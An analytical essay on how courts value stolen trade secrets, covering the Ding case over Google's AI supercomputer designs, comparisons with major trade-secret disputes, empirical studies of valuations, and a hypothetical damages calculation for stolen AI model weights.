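A court could instead start from the cost of developing the secrets, as the guideline's commentary allows. If the thief never used or passed on a secret, this method counts everything the owner spent on it as a loss, even though the owner still has what it paid for. The choice of method can greatly lengthen the recommended prison term. The table shows the terms that the guidelines in force in September 2026 recommended for a first offender convicted of trade-secret theft, with loss as the only adjustment.

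| Loss the judge finds | Levels added | Recommended term |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0–6 months |
| $1m | 14 | 33–41 months |
| $10m | 20 | 63–78 months |
| $100m | 24 | 97–121 months |
| over $550m | 30 | 188–235 months |

The first row matches the range Ding's lawyers proposed. Counting the billions Google had spent on infrastructure would have put him in the last row, with a recommended term of more than 15 years.

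Intended loss is harder to judge. Ding plainly hoped to make money, but someone can plan to profit from a secret without intending its owner to lose money. His slide described a platform "adapted to domestic conditions", meaning conditions in China. The prospective customers he listed included a state-owned supercomputer company, a government think tank and a research institute of the phone company China Mobile. If none of them would have bought the same service from Google, Zhisuan could have succeeded without taking a sale from Google. The same lack of proven intent led to the $0 finding in *Xue*.

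Suppose instead that Ding had expected Zhisuan to earn $50m on revenue of $200m, and that a tenth of that revenue would come from customers who would otherwise have rented computing power from Google. If Google would have kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, the intended loss would be 10% of $200m times 0.3, or $6m. The calculation includes neither the $50m Ding hoped to gain nor Google's development cost.

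Ding's lawyers also relied on Chhabria's view that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of launching his start-up. This argument is weaker than it looks, because even a hopeless plan to take $100m of profit from Google would count as an intended loss of $100m. Zhisuan's failure helps the defence only as evidence that Ding had no definite plan to take business from Google. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests he had no such plan.

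The defence seems to have had the better case on the guideline's wording. That result is uncomfortable, because a court may find no loss when the owner catches a thief early, even if the files could have done great damage had someone else used them. But a judge can respond to that danger by sentencing above the recommended range, without inventing a loss.

Many defendants, including Levandowski, plead guilty and agree on the loss, so they never contest it. In a California case against Liming Li, the two sides agreed on a loss of $206,582.29, according to the defence's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025). Ding went to trial, so his lawyers could argue that the loss was zero.

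### A year less a day

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the same prison term and restitution but a $25,000 fine. The difference is presumably due to a misplaced zero in one of the reports. Even a $25,000 fine would be only 1.4% of the maximum for the theft counts.

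The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* predicted that Ding's sentence would depend on the value of what he took and whether he meant to use it commercially. The sentence is a poor guide to either. It was about twice the top of the range the defence proposed, but the sentencing guidelines also add offence levels for reasons other than loss. Two levels for intending to send a secret abroad and two for abusing a position of trust could have produced a range of 6 to 12 months with no loss. A judge who found a loss of $100m could also have reached the same sentence by going far below the guideline range. The short sentence fits a small loss or none more easily than a large one, but it can't establish a figure.

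Ding's sentence was one day short of a year, which may have had more to do with immigration than with Google. He holds a green card, and under American immigration law a theft sentence of a full year can make a non-citizen much easier to deport.

The $189,000 in restitution probably repaid Google for its help with the investigation, as Levandowski's restitution did, though it looks more like a valuation because the money goes to the victim. Google still had its documents, but its security staff had analysed Ding's laptop logs, traced the uploads and testified at the trial. Divided among the 105 documents, the restitution comes to about $1,800 each, which can hardly be the price of designs for one of the world's most advanced computing systems.

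A case about military technology shows that restitution is a poor measure of a secret's importance or value. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, stole designs for systems that detect nuclear missile launches and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution. His prison term was almost four times as long as Ding's, but his restitution was less than half as large.

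### What investors would pay for Zhisuan

The money investors offered Ding is a second possible measure of value, since he was raising it partly on a promise to copy Google's system. Like the price of Otto in the Waymo case, it reflects how people chose to use their own money.

In spring 2023 Ding and Rongshu's chairman made their first attempt to raise money for the supercomputer project, seeking $5m to $8m. They met three prominent investment firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. Sinovation thought there was demand for the product but wanted more technical detail before it could judge whether the plan would work. Prosecutors claimed that when investors asked such questions, Ding uploaded more Google documents. If so, one use of the documents was to make a sales pitch convincing, and none of the usual damages measures would capture that use.

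He had more success with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that trains and funds start-ups. Its standard terms were $300,000 for 7% of each company, and on 20 November 2023 Ding signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan. If he received the standard sum, the deal valued the whole company at about $4.3m ($300,000 ÷ 0.07).

| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding sought with Rongshu's chairman | $5m–$8m |
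| Value of Zhisuan implied by MiraclePlus's standard terms | $4.3m |
| Possible investment by a state-owned company, as Ding described it | 10m yuan ($1.4m) |
| MiraclePlus's standard investment | $300,000 |
| Restitution to Google | about $189,000 |
| A year's salary at Rongshu | 1.2m yuan ($168,000) |
| Fine | $2,500 or $25,000 |

The $4.3m valuation is a weaker measure than the price of Otto because MiraclePlus offered every company in its programme the same terms, so a start-up with no secrets would have had the same implied value. The price shows that MiraclePlus expected Zhisuan to be worth at least $4.3m, since otherwise it would have overpaid. Ding might have thought Zhisuan was worth more and accepted because the programme also brought training and introductions to other investors.

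MiraclePlus may also have been misled about what it was buying. Prosecutors said that the product in Ding's application video was Google's technology, and that he had set up an email account in a Google vice-president's name to supply his own reference. An investor who believed the video and the reference would have been paying for Ding's supposed seniority and a product he did not own, as well as his skills.

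Even with these reservations, the figure is far below the roughly $566m of stock that Uber agreed to issue for Otto. Each company had a founder who had taken files from Google. But Otto also had a team of engineers with scarce skills and a buyer that was already spending heavily on self-driving cars. Zhisuan had three employees, one of them part-time, and was still looking for a way to pay for chips. Stolen technology is worth no more to a thief than the thief can earn with it, which for Ding was probably close to zero, however much Google had spent on development.

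Rongshu's earlier salary offer also reflected Ding's access to Google's technology. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its software team about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. He was partly right, because engineers may take their general skills to a new employer. The salary would therefore have paid for those skills and his ordinary work as well as for Google's secrets.

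### Sanctions on the investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a partnership owned by one of the funds. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department acted under a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from "significant theft" of American trade secrets.

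The State Department treated the theft as significant, although the judge had called it feeble. Both descriptions can be true because Ding could have taken important designs without having any realistic way to use them. The department did not have to put a price on the designs either. Its spokesman spoke of billions of dollars in annual losses to American industries, but that figure was for trade-secret theft in general.

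For MiraclePlus, the sanctions could easily cost more than the sum Ding has to pay. It invests in many start-ups, and the ban cuts off American money for the two funds and the firm that manages them. That cost depends on how much MiraclePlus had hoped to raise from Americans, not on what Google's designs were worth. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing his conviction. If he wins, he will no longer owe Google the $189,000.

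## The cases compared, and what the wider record of prosecutions shows

The $1.8bn SK agreed to pay LG is about 9,500 times the restitution Ding owes Google. The table compares these two cases with the others. Its second column gives the highest sum that an owner, a prosecutor or a jury attached to the theft at any stage, including any punitive damages in the claim or verdict.

| Case and technology | Highest sum claimed or awarded | Compensation awarded | Paid, agreed or owed | What that payment mostly measured | Payment as share of highest sum |
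|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG v. SK: car batteries | $2.7bn | none | $1.8bn | escape from an import ban | 67% |
| Motorola v. Hytera: two-way radios | $765m | $272m, since reduced on appeal | $232m so far | Hytera's profits, plus punishment | 30% |
| Epic v. Tata: hospital software | $940m | $140m | $280m | development cost, doubled as punishment | 30% |
| Waymo v. Uber: self-driving cars | $1.86bn | none | $245m in shares | the end of a lawsuit | 13% |
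| TriZetto v. Syntel: insurance software | $855m | $70m | $70m | TriZetto's price cuts | 8% |
| AMSC v. Sinovel: wind-turbine software | over $800m | none | $57.5m | all the companies' disputes | 7% |
| T-Mobile v. Huawei: phone-testing robot | $502m | $0 for the theft | $4.8m | breach of contract | 1% |
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua: memory chips | $8.75bn | none | $60m fine; settlements undisclosed | a plea bargain | 0.7% |
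| CNEX v. Huawei: storage chips | $24.5m | $0 | $0 | – | 0% |
| Appian v. Pegasystems: office software | $2.04bn | overturned | nothing yet | – | 0% |
| United States v. Ding: AI supercomputers | none published | none | $0.19m | help with the investigation | – |

In five of the ten cases with a percentage, the payment was about 7% or less of the highest sum, and only SK agreed to pay more than a third. Neither a large claim nor advanced technology ensured a large payment. The largest claim, for Micron's designs, led to a fine of less than 1% of that claim. An eleven-page spreadsheet about hospital software cost Tata nearly 1,500 times as much as Ding must repay for 2,425 pages on Google's AI supercomputers.

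What the defendant had gained or stood to lose explains more. SK had two factories at stake, and Hytera had ten years of sales. Ding had earned nothing from Google's secrets, and Huawei had earned nothing from CNEX's. Tata is the main exception, because it owed a large sum without any proven profit from the spreadsheet.

The percentages also depend on who set the highest sum. LG made its demand to a company that could refuse it, whereas a plaintiff can easily inflate a claim in court. Measured against the 5 trillion won that LG said SK had saved on research, SK's payment would be 40% rather than 67%. Half of Tata's $280m was punitive damages, so the compensation alone was 15% of what the jury had awarded.

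### Values in 95 prosecutions

These disputes became well known partly because the sums were so large. *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?* (Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat, 2015) covers a broader set of cases, with 95 prosecutions of 147 defendants through 2008 under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that made trade-secret theft a federal crime. The law firm Perkins Coie counted about 96 such cases up to January 2009, so the collection is nearly complete. However, the paper has low estimates of value for only 29 secrets, most of which also have a high estimate.

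In 2008 prices, the low estimates averaged $4.47m, with 79% under $5m, and the high estimates averaged $26.3m. A few large values pull both averages up. For the 16 secrets with two different estimates, the study also gives average logarithms, which convert to a typical low estimate of about $230,000 and a typical high estimate of about $3m. A secret's high estimate was typically about 13 times its low one, but with so few cases, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 50.

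Reid and colleagues found that both sets of estimates fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. This shape appears when a quantity changes by random proportions rather than random amounts. Suppose a secret worth $1m is equally likely to double or halve in value each year. After two years it has a 25% chance of being worth $4m, a 50% chance of being worth $1m, and a 25% chance of being worth $250,000. The median is still $1m, but the average has risen to $1.56m. After ten years the median remains $1m, the average is $9.3m, and about one secret in a thousand is worth over $1bn.

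The study derives its prediction from Gibrat's law, which holds that firms grow by random percentages whatever their size. The fit is only modest evidence for this explanation. The tests failed to reject a lognormal shape, but that does not confirm one, especially with only 29 values. The shape could also come from how the values were estimated. An expert may multiply sales by a profit margin, a share due to the secret and a number of years, and the product of several uncertain numbers tends towards a lognormal shape.

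Lognormal distributions also occasionally produce enormous values, which makes one exclusion from the study hard to defend. The researchers dropped a $108m valuation of source code stolen from Lucent, a telecoms-equipment maker, because it was seven standard deviations from the mean. Including it would raise the average low estimate from $4.47m to $7.9m.

### Method or estimator

The study claims, surprisingly, that the choice of valuation method made no significant difference. Among the 21 low estimates for which the researchers knew the method, averages ranged from $207,000 for the five based on actual damages to almost $11m for the four based on research and development costs. This 53-fold difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases for each method.

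Reid and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be too small to detect a difference. They also suggest that the methods share one economic theory and are different ways of estimating the same value. Their data can't establish this, because each method's average comes from a different group of secrets. When two methods are applied to the same theft, the results can be far apart, as they were in TriZetto's case.

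The study provides better evidence that an estimate depends on who makes it, because it compares low and high figures for the same secret. Reid and colleagues think the gap between those figures supports the view that a valuation depends on the interests of whoever offers it. This is plausible, given how far apart the two sides' figures were in *Xue*. But they sorted the estimates by size, not by author, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from victims, prosecutors or defendants.

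### Working backwards from prison terms

The researchers also inferred a value from each prison sentence by working backwards through the sentencing guidelines. They found the offence level whose recommended range was centred on the actual sentence, then subtracted the levels unrelated to loss, which were six for every defendant, two more for an insider and two for a charge of economic espionage. They looked up the remainder in the loss table. For an employee sentenced to 24 months, for instance, the offence level is 16. Subtracting the six standard levels and the two for an insider leaves eight, which correspond to a loss of $70,000.

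This gave an average of $241,300 across 41 cases, about 5% of the average low estimate. In the 20 cases that could be compared directly, the inferred value was below the low estimate 16 times and below the high estimate 19 times. Reid and colleagues concluded that judges were using conservative valuations and that prosecutors were not getting the full benefit of the law.

But judges give short sentences for many reasons, and the method attributes every short sentence to a low valuation. It would value Google's secrets at $10,000 or less based on Ding's sentence of a year less a day. The study quotes a speaker who recalled two cases in which the Justice Department had in effect said, "We cannot value [the trade secret]", and the defendants got probation. The method would value those secrets at close to zero, even though the department had said only that it could not value them.

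It is just as hard to infer a dollar value from other sentences. Mondaq's *Sentencing Disparities Can Lead to Increased Uncertainty for Victim Companies* contrasts a biotech chief executive with a former teacher who had conspired to steal exam questions. The executive received 12 months and a day in a case involving more than $101m, while the teacher received 10 months in a case where restitution was $135,000.

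### Newer data

Prosecutions are still rare. By August 2026, TRAC, a data service at Syracuse University, had counted six that fiscal year under the main trade-secret theft statute. Trade-secret owners filed a record 1,500 federal civil cases in 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says*.

In *Surprisingly Small*, Searle and Vivian (2021) built a larger collection of prosecutions, with 214 criminal cases from 1996 to 2020. They could value 87 of the secrets, all taken from publicly listed companies. The values ran from $7,500 to $3.16bn. The average was about $95m, and the most valuable secret alone accounted for $36m of that. The geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, was $2.7m.

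If these values are lognormal, the gap between the two averages implies that about two-thirds of the secrets were worth between $0.2m and $39m. That range is a reasonable starting point for valuing a secret when we know only that its theft led to a prosecution. But its width depends heavily on the few largest cases, and some of the values include estimates worked back from the sentences courts imposed.

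Searle and Vivian also tried to value the stolen secrets by the fall in the victim's share price when the theft became public. Over eleven days around the announcement, the average change, after adjusting for the wider market, was no more than 0.15% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But 0.15% of a $100bn company is $150m, so the result doesn't rule out large losses. When the defendants included a company, the victim's shares fell by 6% to 7%. There were only seven such cases, but the result makes sense because a rival company can use a secret much sooner than most individuals can.

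The best civil data come from Rowe's *Unpacking Trade Secret Damages*, a study of about 150 federal cases that went to trial and ended between 2000 and 2014. The average award for trade secrets was $11.35m, adjusted for inflation, but the median was zero. About a quarter of awards exceeded $1m, and a tenth exceeded $15m. According to Patently-O's *Unpacking Trade Secret Damages* (2016), ten cases made up half of the roughly $2.4bn that courts awarded. The largest award, $919.9m to the chemical company DuPont, accounted for more than a third of the total, and an appeals court later threw it out. Rowe also found higher awards for business information than for technical secrets, so the overall average is a doubtful guide to the value of stolen technology.

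Awards since then have been just as uneven. The average award was about $1m in 2019 and nearly $18m in 2021, according to Above the Law's *3 Takeaways From The 2023 Lex Machina Trade Secret Litigation Report* (2023). Legal Newsline reported that juries awarded more than $716m in actual damages and $510m in punitive damages from 2023 to 2025, so punitive damages made up about 42% of the total. In the first half of 2025, two cases accounted for over 60% of all damages, according to *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025), a review by the consultancy CRA.

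### Which thefts enter the record

These collections include a theft only if the owner discovers it, someone takes it to court, and a figure from the case becomes public, so none of them is a random sample of thefts.

Clumsy thieves are more likely to be caught. Hytera copied Motorola's coding errors, and the company that stole PPG's secrets asked PPG's own supplier for the same moulds. A company that used a stolen file only to avoid a dead end in its research would leave far less evidence. Even thefts that are discovered can stay hidden for years, and Appian took eight years to learn of Pegasystems' spy. Thieves who are good at hiding a theft may well be good at using what they took, so the record probably understates what thieves gain.

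Both high and low values are missing from the record because some thefts are never reported or investigated. Searle and Vivian explain that victims may stay silent out of embarrassment, to protect business relationships, or because a trial could reveal more of the secret. The last reason matters most to owners whose secrets are still valuable, so high values are lost when they stay silent. At the low end, Reid and colleagues cite a 2007 newspaper article that described the FBI as unlikely to investigate fraud losses below $150,000. Such a threshold also gives victims a reason to estimate high, because the FBI asks them to estimate the value of what they lost.

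An owner will usually sue for damages only if the claim is worth more than the legal costs and the defendant can pay. Civil cases therefore involve richer defendants, whose larger sales and research budgets raise awards based on profits or avoided costs. Prosecutors can pursue people with no money, which may help explain why the typical valuation in criminal cases is low.

Finally, most cases end without a public sum. About 65% of federal trade-secret cases that closed between 2023 and 2025 probably settled, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026). Companies have more reason to disclose a settlement when it is large enough to matter to investors, so the known settlements are probably larger than undisclosed ones such as UMC's. Press coverage adds to this bias when a verdict gets more attention than its later reduction. In 2024 a jury awarded the insulin-pump maker Insulet $452m,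 which a judge cut to $59.4m in 2025.

### Which disputes reach trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argues that tried cases are not a representative sample of disputes. Its model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant departed from what the law requires. Plaintiffs win the cases beyond a certain point on the line and lose the rest. Each side estimates where its case falls, with some error, and uses that estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. As in the settlement formula, the case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance is too far above the defendant's.

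An error in judging a case's strength matters much more near the dividing point than far from it. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Suppose the plaintiff places its case exactly on the point and the defendant places it one standard deviation below. The plaintiff will put its chances of winning at 50%, and the defendant will put them at 16%. If they instead place the case two and three standard deviations below the point, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. If a gap of more than four percentage points prevents a settlement, as in the earlier example of a $1,000m claim, the first case goes to trial and the second settles. Because close cases are the ones that go to trial, Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of them if both sides had the same amount at stake.

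The prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials has not held up well. Klerman and Lee point out that it applies only as the parties' errors approach zero, when almost every case would settle. Priest and Klein thought that about 99% of American cases settled, but the true share is closer to two-thirds, because judges decide many of the rest without a trial. In models where one side knows more than the other, plaintiffs can win any proportion of trials.

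The broader claim that tried cases differ from settled ones has much more support. In one study of medical malpractice, 10% of claims that involved a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. But a study of contingency-fee cases in New York found almost no difference between the expected value of trial awards and the value of settlements.

Owners of trade secrets win far more than half of their trials. They won 16 of 20 in the first half of 2025, by CRA's count, and over 80% of all judgments between 2017 and 2022, according to Stout (2024). Priest and Klein's model can explain this if owners have more at stake than defendants, for example because they have other secrets to protect. But the model also assumes that the two sides agree on the damages, which are often what they disagree about most in trade-secret cases.

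Suppose both sides give the owner an 80% chance of winning, but the owner thinks a win would bring $500m and the defendant thinks it would bring $50m. The owner then values its claim at $400m while the defendant expects to lose $40m, so they cannot settle even though they agree on who will probably win. The owner will usually win such a trial but may receive very little. This fits Rowe's data, in which about half of the trials ended without trade-secret damages and some owners won only an injunction.

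If disagreements of this kind are common, cases will tend to settle privately when the secret's value is easy to agree on, and public awards will come disproportionately from cases where the secret is hardest to value. This would make the awards less reliable, but not consistently too high or too low.

### When a figure is a floor, a ceiling or neither

Before using an award to estimate a technology's value, a reader should subtract any punitive damages and check whether a later court changed the rest. The remaining amount may set a limit on the technology's value to the owner or to the thief, but rarely to both.

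A secret was worth at least as much to its owner as the lost profit the owner proved, such as Motorola's $214m. A buyer that agreed a price before any dispute, as Jinhua did, expected to gain at least that much from everything in the deal. If the owner had to prove which sales came from the secret, or if the court counted only one country or a few years, the thief gained at least as much as the court's award of its profits.

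If the estimate is sound, avoided development cost is the most the thief could have gained by stealing the technology, though the technology itself may earn more. The thief's total profit on a product is the most the secret could have earned the thief by the time that profit was measured. The owner's highest claim is roughly the most it lost, since an owner has little reason to ask for less than it can argue for.

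Many figures establish neither a minimum nor a maximum for the technology's value. They include fines set by a plea bargain or a statutory maximum, restitution for the cost of an investigation, prison terms, and awards of zero for the theft, as in Huawei's civil trials. A settlement can be used to value the technology only if separate evidence shows what else was at stake, such as SK's factories in Georgia.

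## Applying the courts' measures to stolen model weights

None of the cases in that comparison involved model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Any account of what a court might award must therefore apply the usual measures to a hypothetical theft. The result can't predict an award, but it shows which facts a court would need and how much the sum would depend on each.

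### Whether weights are trade secrets

The federal definition covers technical information in any form, which includes a file of numbers. The weights of a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers, also have economic value because rivals lack them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes researchers at RAND, a policy institute, who explain that weights combine the results of computing power, processed data and better training methods, and that in some cases a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are no longer secret, so this law does not protect them.

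Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies already rely on trade-secret law, partly because other intellectual property law offers their technology little protection. In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, xAI listed model weights among the things it protects as trade secrets. But that was the company's own description, and the AI companies' suits have not yet produced a ruling on weights.

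A developer would also have to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. xAI pointed to background checks, encrypted disks and confidentiality agreements. Courts differ on how much protection is enough. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review* describes a 2025 ruling that confidentiality agreements alone were enough at the start of a case. In another case the same year, an appeals court rejected the claim of a man who had emailed a list of insurance brokers to colleagues without marking it confidential or setting a password.

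Closely guarded weights on a company's own servers should pass this test, but models inside phone apps may not. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of those, the developers had left the models unprotected. Someone who extracts a model from an app on their own phone could also argue that this is reverse engineering, which the law allows.

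Damages for stolen weights could depend on whether courts allow distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out the argument that distillation differs from taking apart a product one has bought, because the developer chose to sell access to the model and keep the model itself. If courts nonetheless treat distillation as lawful, the weights remain secret, since a distilled model has different weights, but stealing them would give a rival an advantage only until it could have distilled a good enough imitation. If courts treat distillation as theft, an honest rival would need longer to develop a comparable model, and damages could be larger.

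### What the AI companies' suits have produced

The engineer in xAI's complaint was Xuechen Li, who helped train the company's chatbot, Grok. xAI alleged that in July 2025 he copied xAI's files to his own storage and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It wrote that the stolen secrets could save OpenAI and other competitors "billions in R&D dollars" and years of work, but that estimate is too vague to count as a valuation. The billions that xAI said it had invested in its intellectual property as a whole cover far more than the files Li allegedly copied.

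xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version in June, this time without letting xAI try again. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new hire to talk about past work was not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). The suit ended before anyone had to prove what the secrets were worth.

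Apple's suit against OpenAI has gone further, but it concerns hardware. In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking secrets about product design, manufacturing and suppliers to help OpenAI build its first devices. OpenAI denies this. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported after a hearing that Judge Edward Davila was "highly likely" to ban use of the information. Two days after the hearing, he instead approved an agreement. The defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect devices and accounts that hold it, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

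Apple wants damages as well as a permanent order, but neither account reports a sum. Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*). If OpenAI has sold few devices by then, Apple may have to base its damages claim on the development costs OpenAI avoided, as Comet did against XP. OpenAI has alleged that an employee who returned to Apple sent himself more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files. If OpenAI brings a claim over those files, any settlement would reflect the difference between the two companies' claims, as UMC's payment to Micron did.

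### How long a head start lasts

Most of the courts' measures depend on how long the thief's advantage lasted. The Federal Circuit explained how to work this out in *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas*, a case about sensors that adjust a screen's brightness to the surrounding light. In 2004, during merger talks, the company now called ams-OSRAM showed a sensor design to Intersil, now Renesas. The talks failed, and Intersil used the design in its own products.

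*Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas* (Crouch, 2025) describes how the court measured the head start in April 2025. The court first asked when Intersil could have learned the secret lawfully. It chose 28 February 2005, when the owner put a sensor with the design on sale, because an engineer could have worked out the design in about a week. The court used this date even though Intersil did not work out the design until January 2006. It then asked how long Intersil would have needed to build the design into its own product, and accepted the trial judge's figure of 26 months because Intersil had little experience with such sensors. The head start therefore ended in late April 2007.

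Sales after that date could still count. Apple had approved Intersil as a supplier for the iPod Touch in September 2006, during the head start, and Intersil could not have made any of the iPod sales without that approval. The court let ams-OSRAM recover Intersil's whole profit on those sales, $8.5m. Intersil had argued for a head start of seven months, which would have ended a year before Apple's approval. ams-OSRAM might then have recovered nothing for the iPod sales.

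Intersil's profit from the secret made up only about 17% of the agreed final judgment, which the winner's law firm, Munck Wilson Mandala, reports was $51.7m after 17 years. The judge also awarded $17.1m in exemplary damages, reduced from the jury's $64m, and about $7m for breach of contract on other products. The rest was presumably mostly interest and legal fees.

Anyone who bought the sensor could examine its design, but a customer who pays to use a closed model over the internet does not receive its weights. Releasing such a model therefore does not make its weights easy to obtain, though a rival can lawfully obtain another model that is about as good.

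If the best downloadable model is three months behind the best closed models on public sale, anyone could download a model as good as the stolen one about three months after the stolen one's release. An AI company with its own servers could offer the downloadable model to customers almost at once, so the head start would be about three months. It would be longer if the thief took a model that its developer had not yet released, or if the downloadable model did well on benchmarks but worse in customers' work.

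### An imaginary theft

Suppose an established AI company copies the weights of a competitor's frontier model on the day the competitor releases it. The company already has data centres and paying customers, so it can start selling the stolen model immediately. Ding had neither, so a thief like him would have little profit for a court to measure.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing the model | $500m | assumed, within a published range |
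| Head start | 3 months | assumed |
| Rival's revenue from the model | $6bn a year | assumed |
| Rival's profit margin | 40% | assumed |
| Share of that profit due to the weights | 50% | assumed |
| Share of the rival's sales taken from the developer | 20% | assumed |
| Developer's incremental margin | 50% | assumed |
| Licence fee | $1bn a year | assumed |

The $500m cost is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' estimate that leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If $300m of the $500m went on computing power and $200m on staff, and the rival's staff cost 30% less, as in the Epic case, the rival would have spent $440m to develop the model itself, $60m less than the developer. The rival also has to pay to run the stolen model on its own systems. If that costs $40m, its net saving is $400m.

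This result depends heavily on what the published cost includes. If failed experiments brought the developer's full cost to $2bn, the same steps would give a saving of about $1.7bn. The developer would have a strong reason to argue for the higher figure, but an honest rival might avoid many of those failures. A company's entire research budget is also too broad a measure of one model's cost, just as LG's research budget was too broad a measure of the cost of 22 battery secrets.

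The rival's profit is easier to calculate. In three months it sells $1.5bn of access to the model, and 40% of that, or $600m, is profit. It would have made only $300m over the same period by offering the best downloadable model, so a court that apportions the profit would attribute the other $300m to the weights and award that amount. Comparing the $600m with the profit from having no model at all would give the weights too much credit, because the rival could have used a free one.

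The developer's lost profits are smaller. If 20% of the rival's $1.5bn in sales came from customers who would otherwise have paid the developer, the developer lost $300m in revenue and, at an incremental margin of 50%, $150m in profit. A court could add the rival's profit on the other 80% of its sales. That is 80% of the rival's $300m total profit, or $240m, which would bring the award to $390m.

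The avoided development cost of $400m is higher than any of these sums, but it overstates what the theft was worth to the rival. Instead of spending $440m on its own model, an honest rival could wait three months and download one for free, giving up only $300m in extra profit. The theft was therefore worth $300m to the rival.

The ams-OSRAM ruling on later sales could increase the award. Suppose that during the three months the rival uses the stolen model to win three-year contracts worth $500m a year, which it could not have won otherwise. At a 40% margin, those contracts yield $600m in profit over their lifetime, twice the $300m in the basic calculation. A court might count all of it, as the Federal Circuit did with the iPod sales. The comparison is weaker if customers can leave the contracts early or switch easily to another model, because the rival then has to keep winning their business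 after the head start ends.

### What a model licence would cost

At $1bn a year, a three-month licence comes to $250m. Both companies could have accepted this price, because it is more than the $150m the developer stood to lose and less than the $300m the weights would earn the rival. But if the developer sold licences only by the year, the rival would have had to pay $1bn for an advantage worth $300m. It would have refused, so the two companies would have had to agree on a shorter licence or make no deal.

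Real licence fees would be better evidence than an assumed fee, but a fee for access to a model is not a price for its weights. For two years, Apple has had a partnership with OpenAI that puts ChatGPT into Apple's software. In such a deal, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, in which case the fee also pays for running and maintaining the service.

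Suppose a phone maker pays $1bn a year for access, of which $400m covers computing power and $100m covers support. Only the remaining $500m pays for the use of the model, so the royalty for three months falls from $250m to $125m. That is less than the $150m the developer would lose to a competitor, so the developer would not have licensed the model to that competitor on the phone maker's terms. A company that holds the weights can also modify the model and sell it to others, which a customer with only access can't do. The developer might charge much more for a copy of the weights, or refuse to sell one at any price, as Micron might have refused to license its memory-chip designs to Jinhua.

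Deals that combine a licence with hiring are harder to interpret because outsiders usually see only the total price. If a large company pays a start-up $1bn to license its models and hire most of its researchers, and would have paid $700m for the researchers alone, the models account for $300m. Uber's purchase of Otto led to the same argument over how much of the price was for "talent, not technology".

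Some companies do sell licences that give the customer a copy of the model. Makers of face-recognition software, for example, license models to app developers, who include them in their apps. Sun and colleagues estimated that someone who stole such a model could save up to millions of dollars in licence fees and research costs. These licences are closer in form to a sale of weights, but the price of a model small enough to run on a phone in 2020 is a poor guide to the price of a frontier model.

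### How far the results spread

The table shows the same calculation with head starts of six and 26 months, both longer than before, and all other inputs unchanged. The six-month figure is another assumption, for a rival that has to wait longer for a free model its customers will accept. The 26-month figure comes from the ams-OSRAM case.

| Measure | 3 months | 6 months | 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
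| Developer's lost profits | $150m | $300m | $1,300m |
| Reasonable royalty | $250m | $500m | $2,167m |
| Rival's profit due to the weights | $300m | $600m | $2,600m |
| Lost profits plus rival's profit not already counted | $390m | $780m | $3,380m |
| Avoided development cost | $400m | $400m | $400m |

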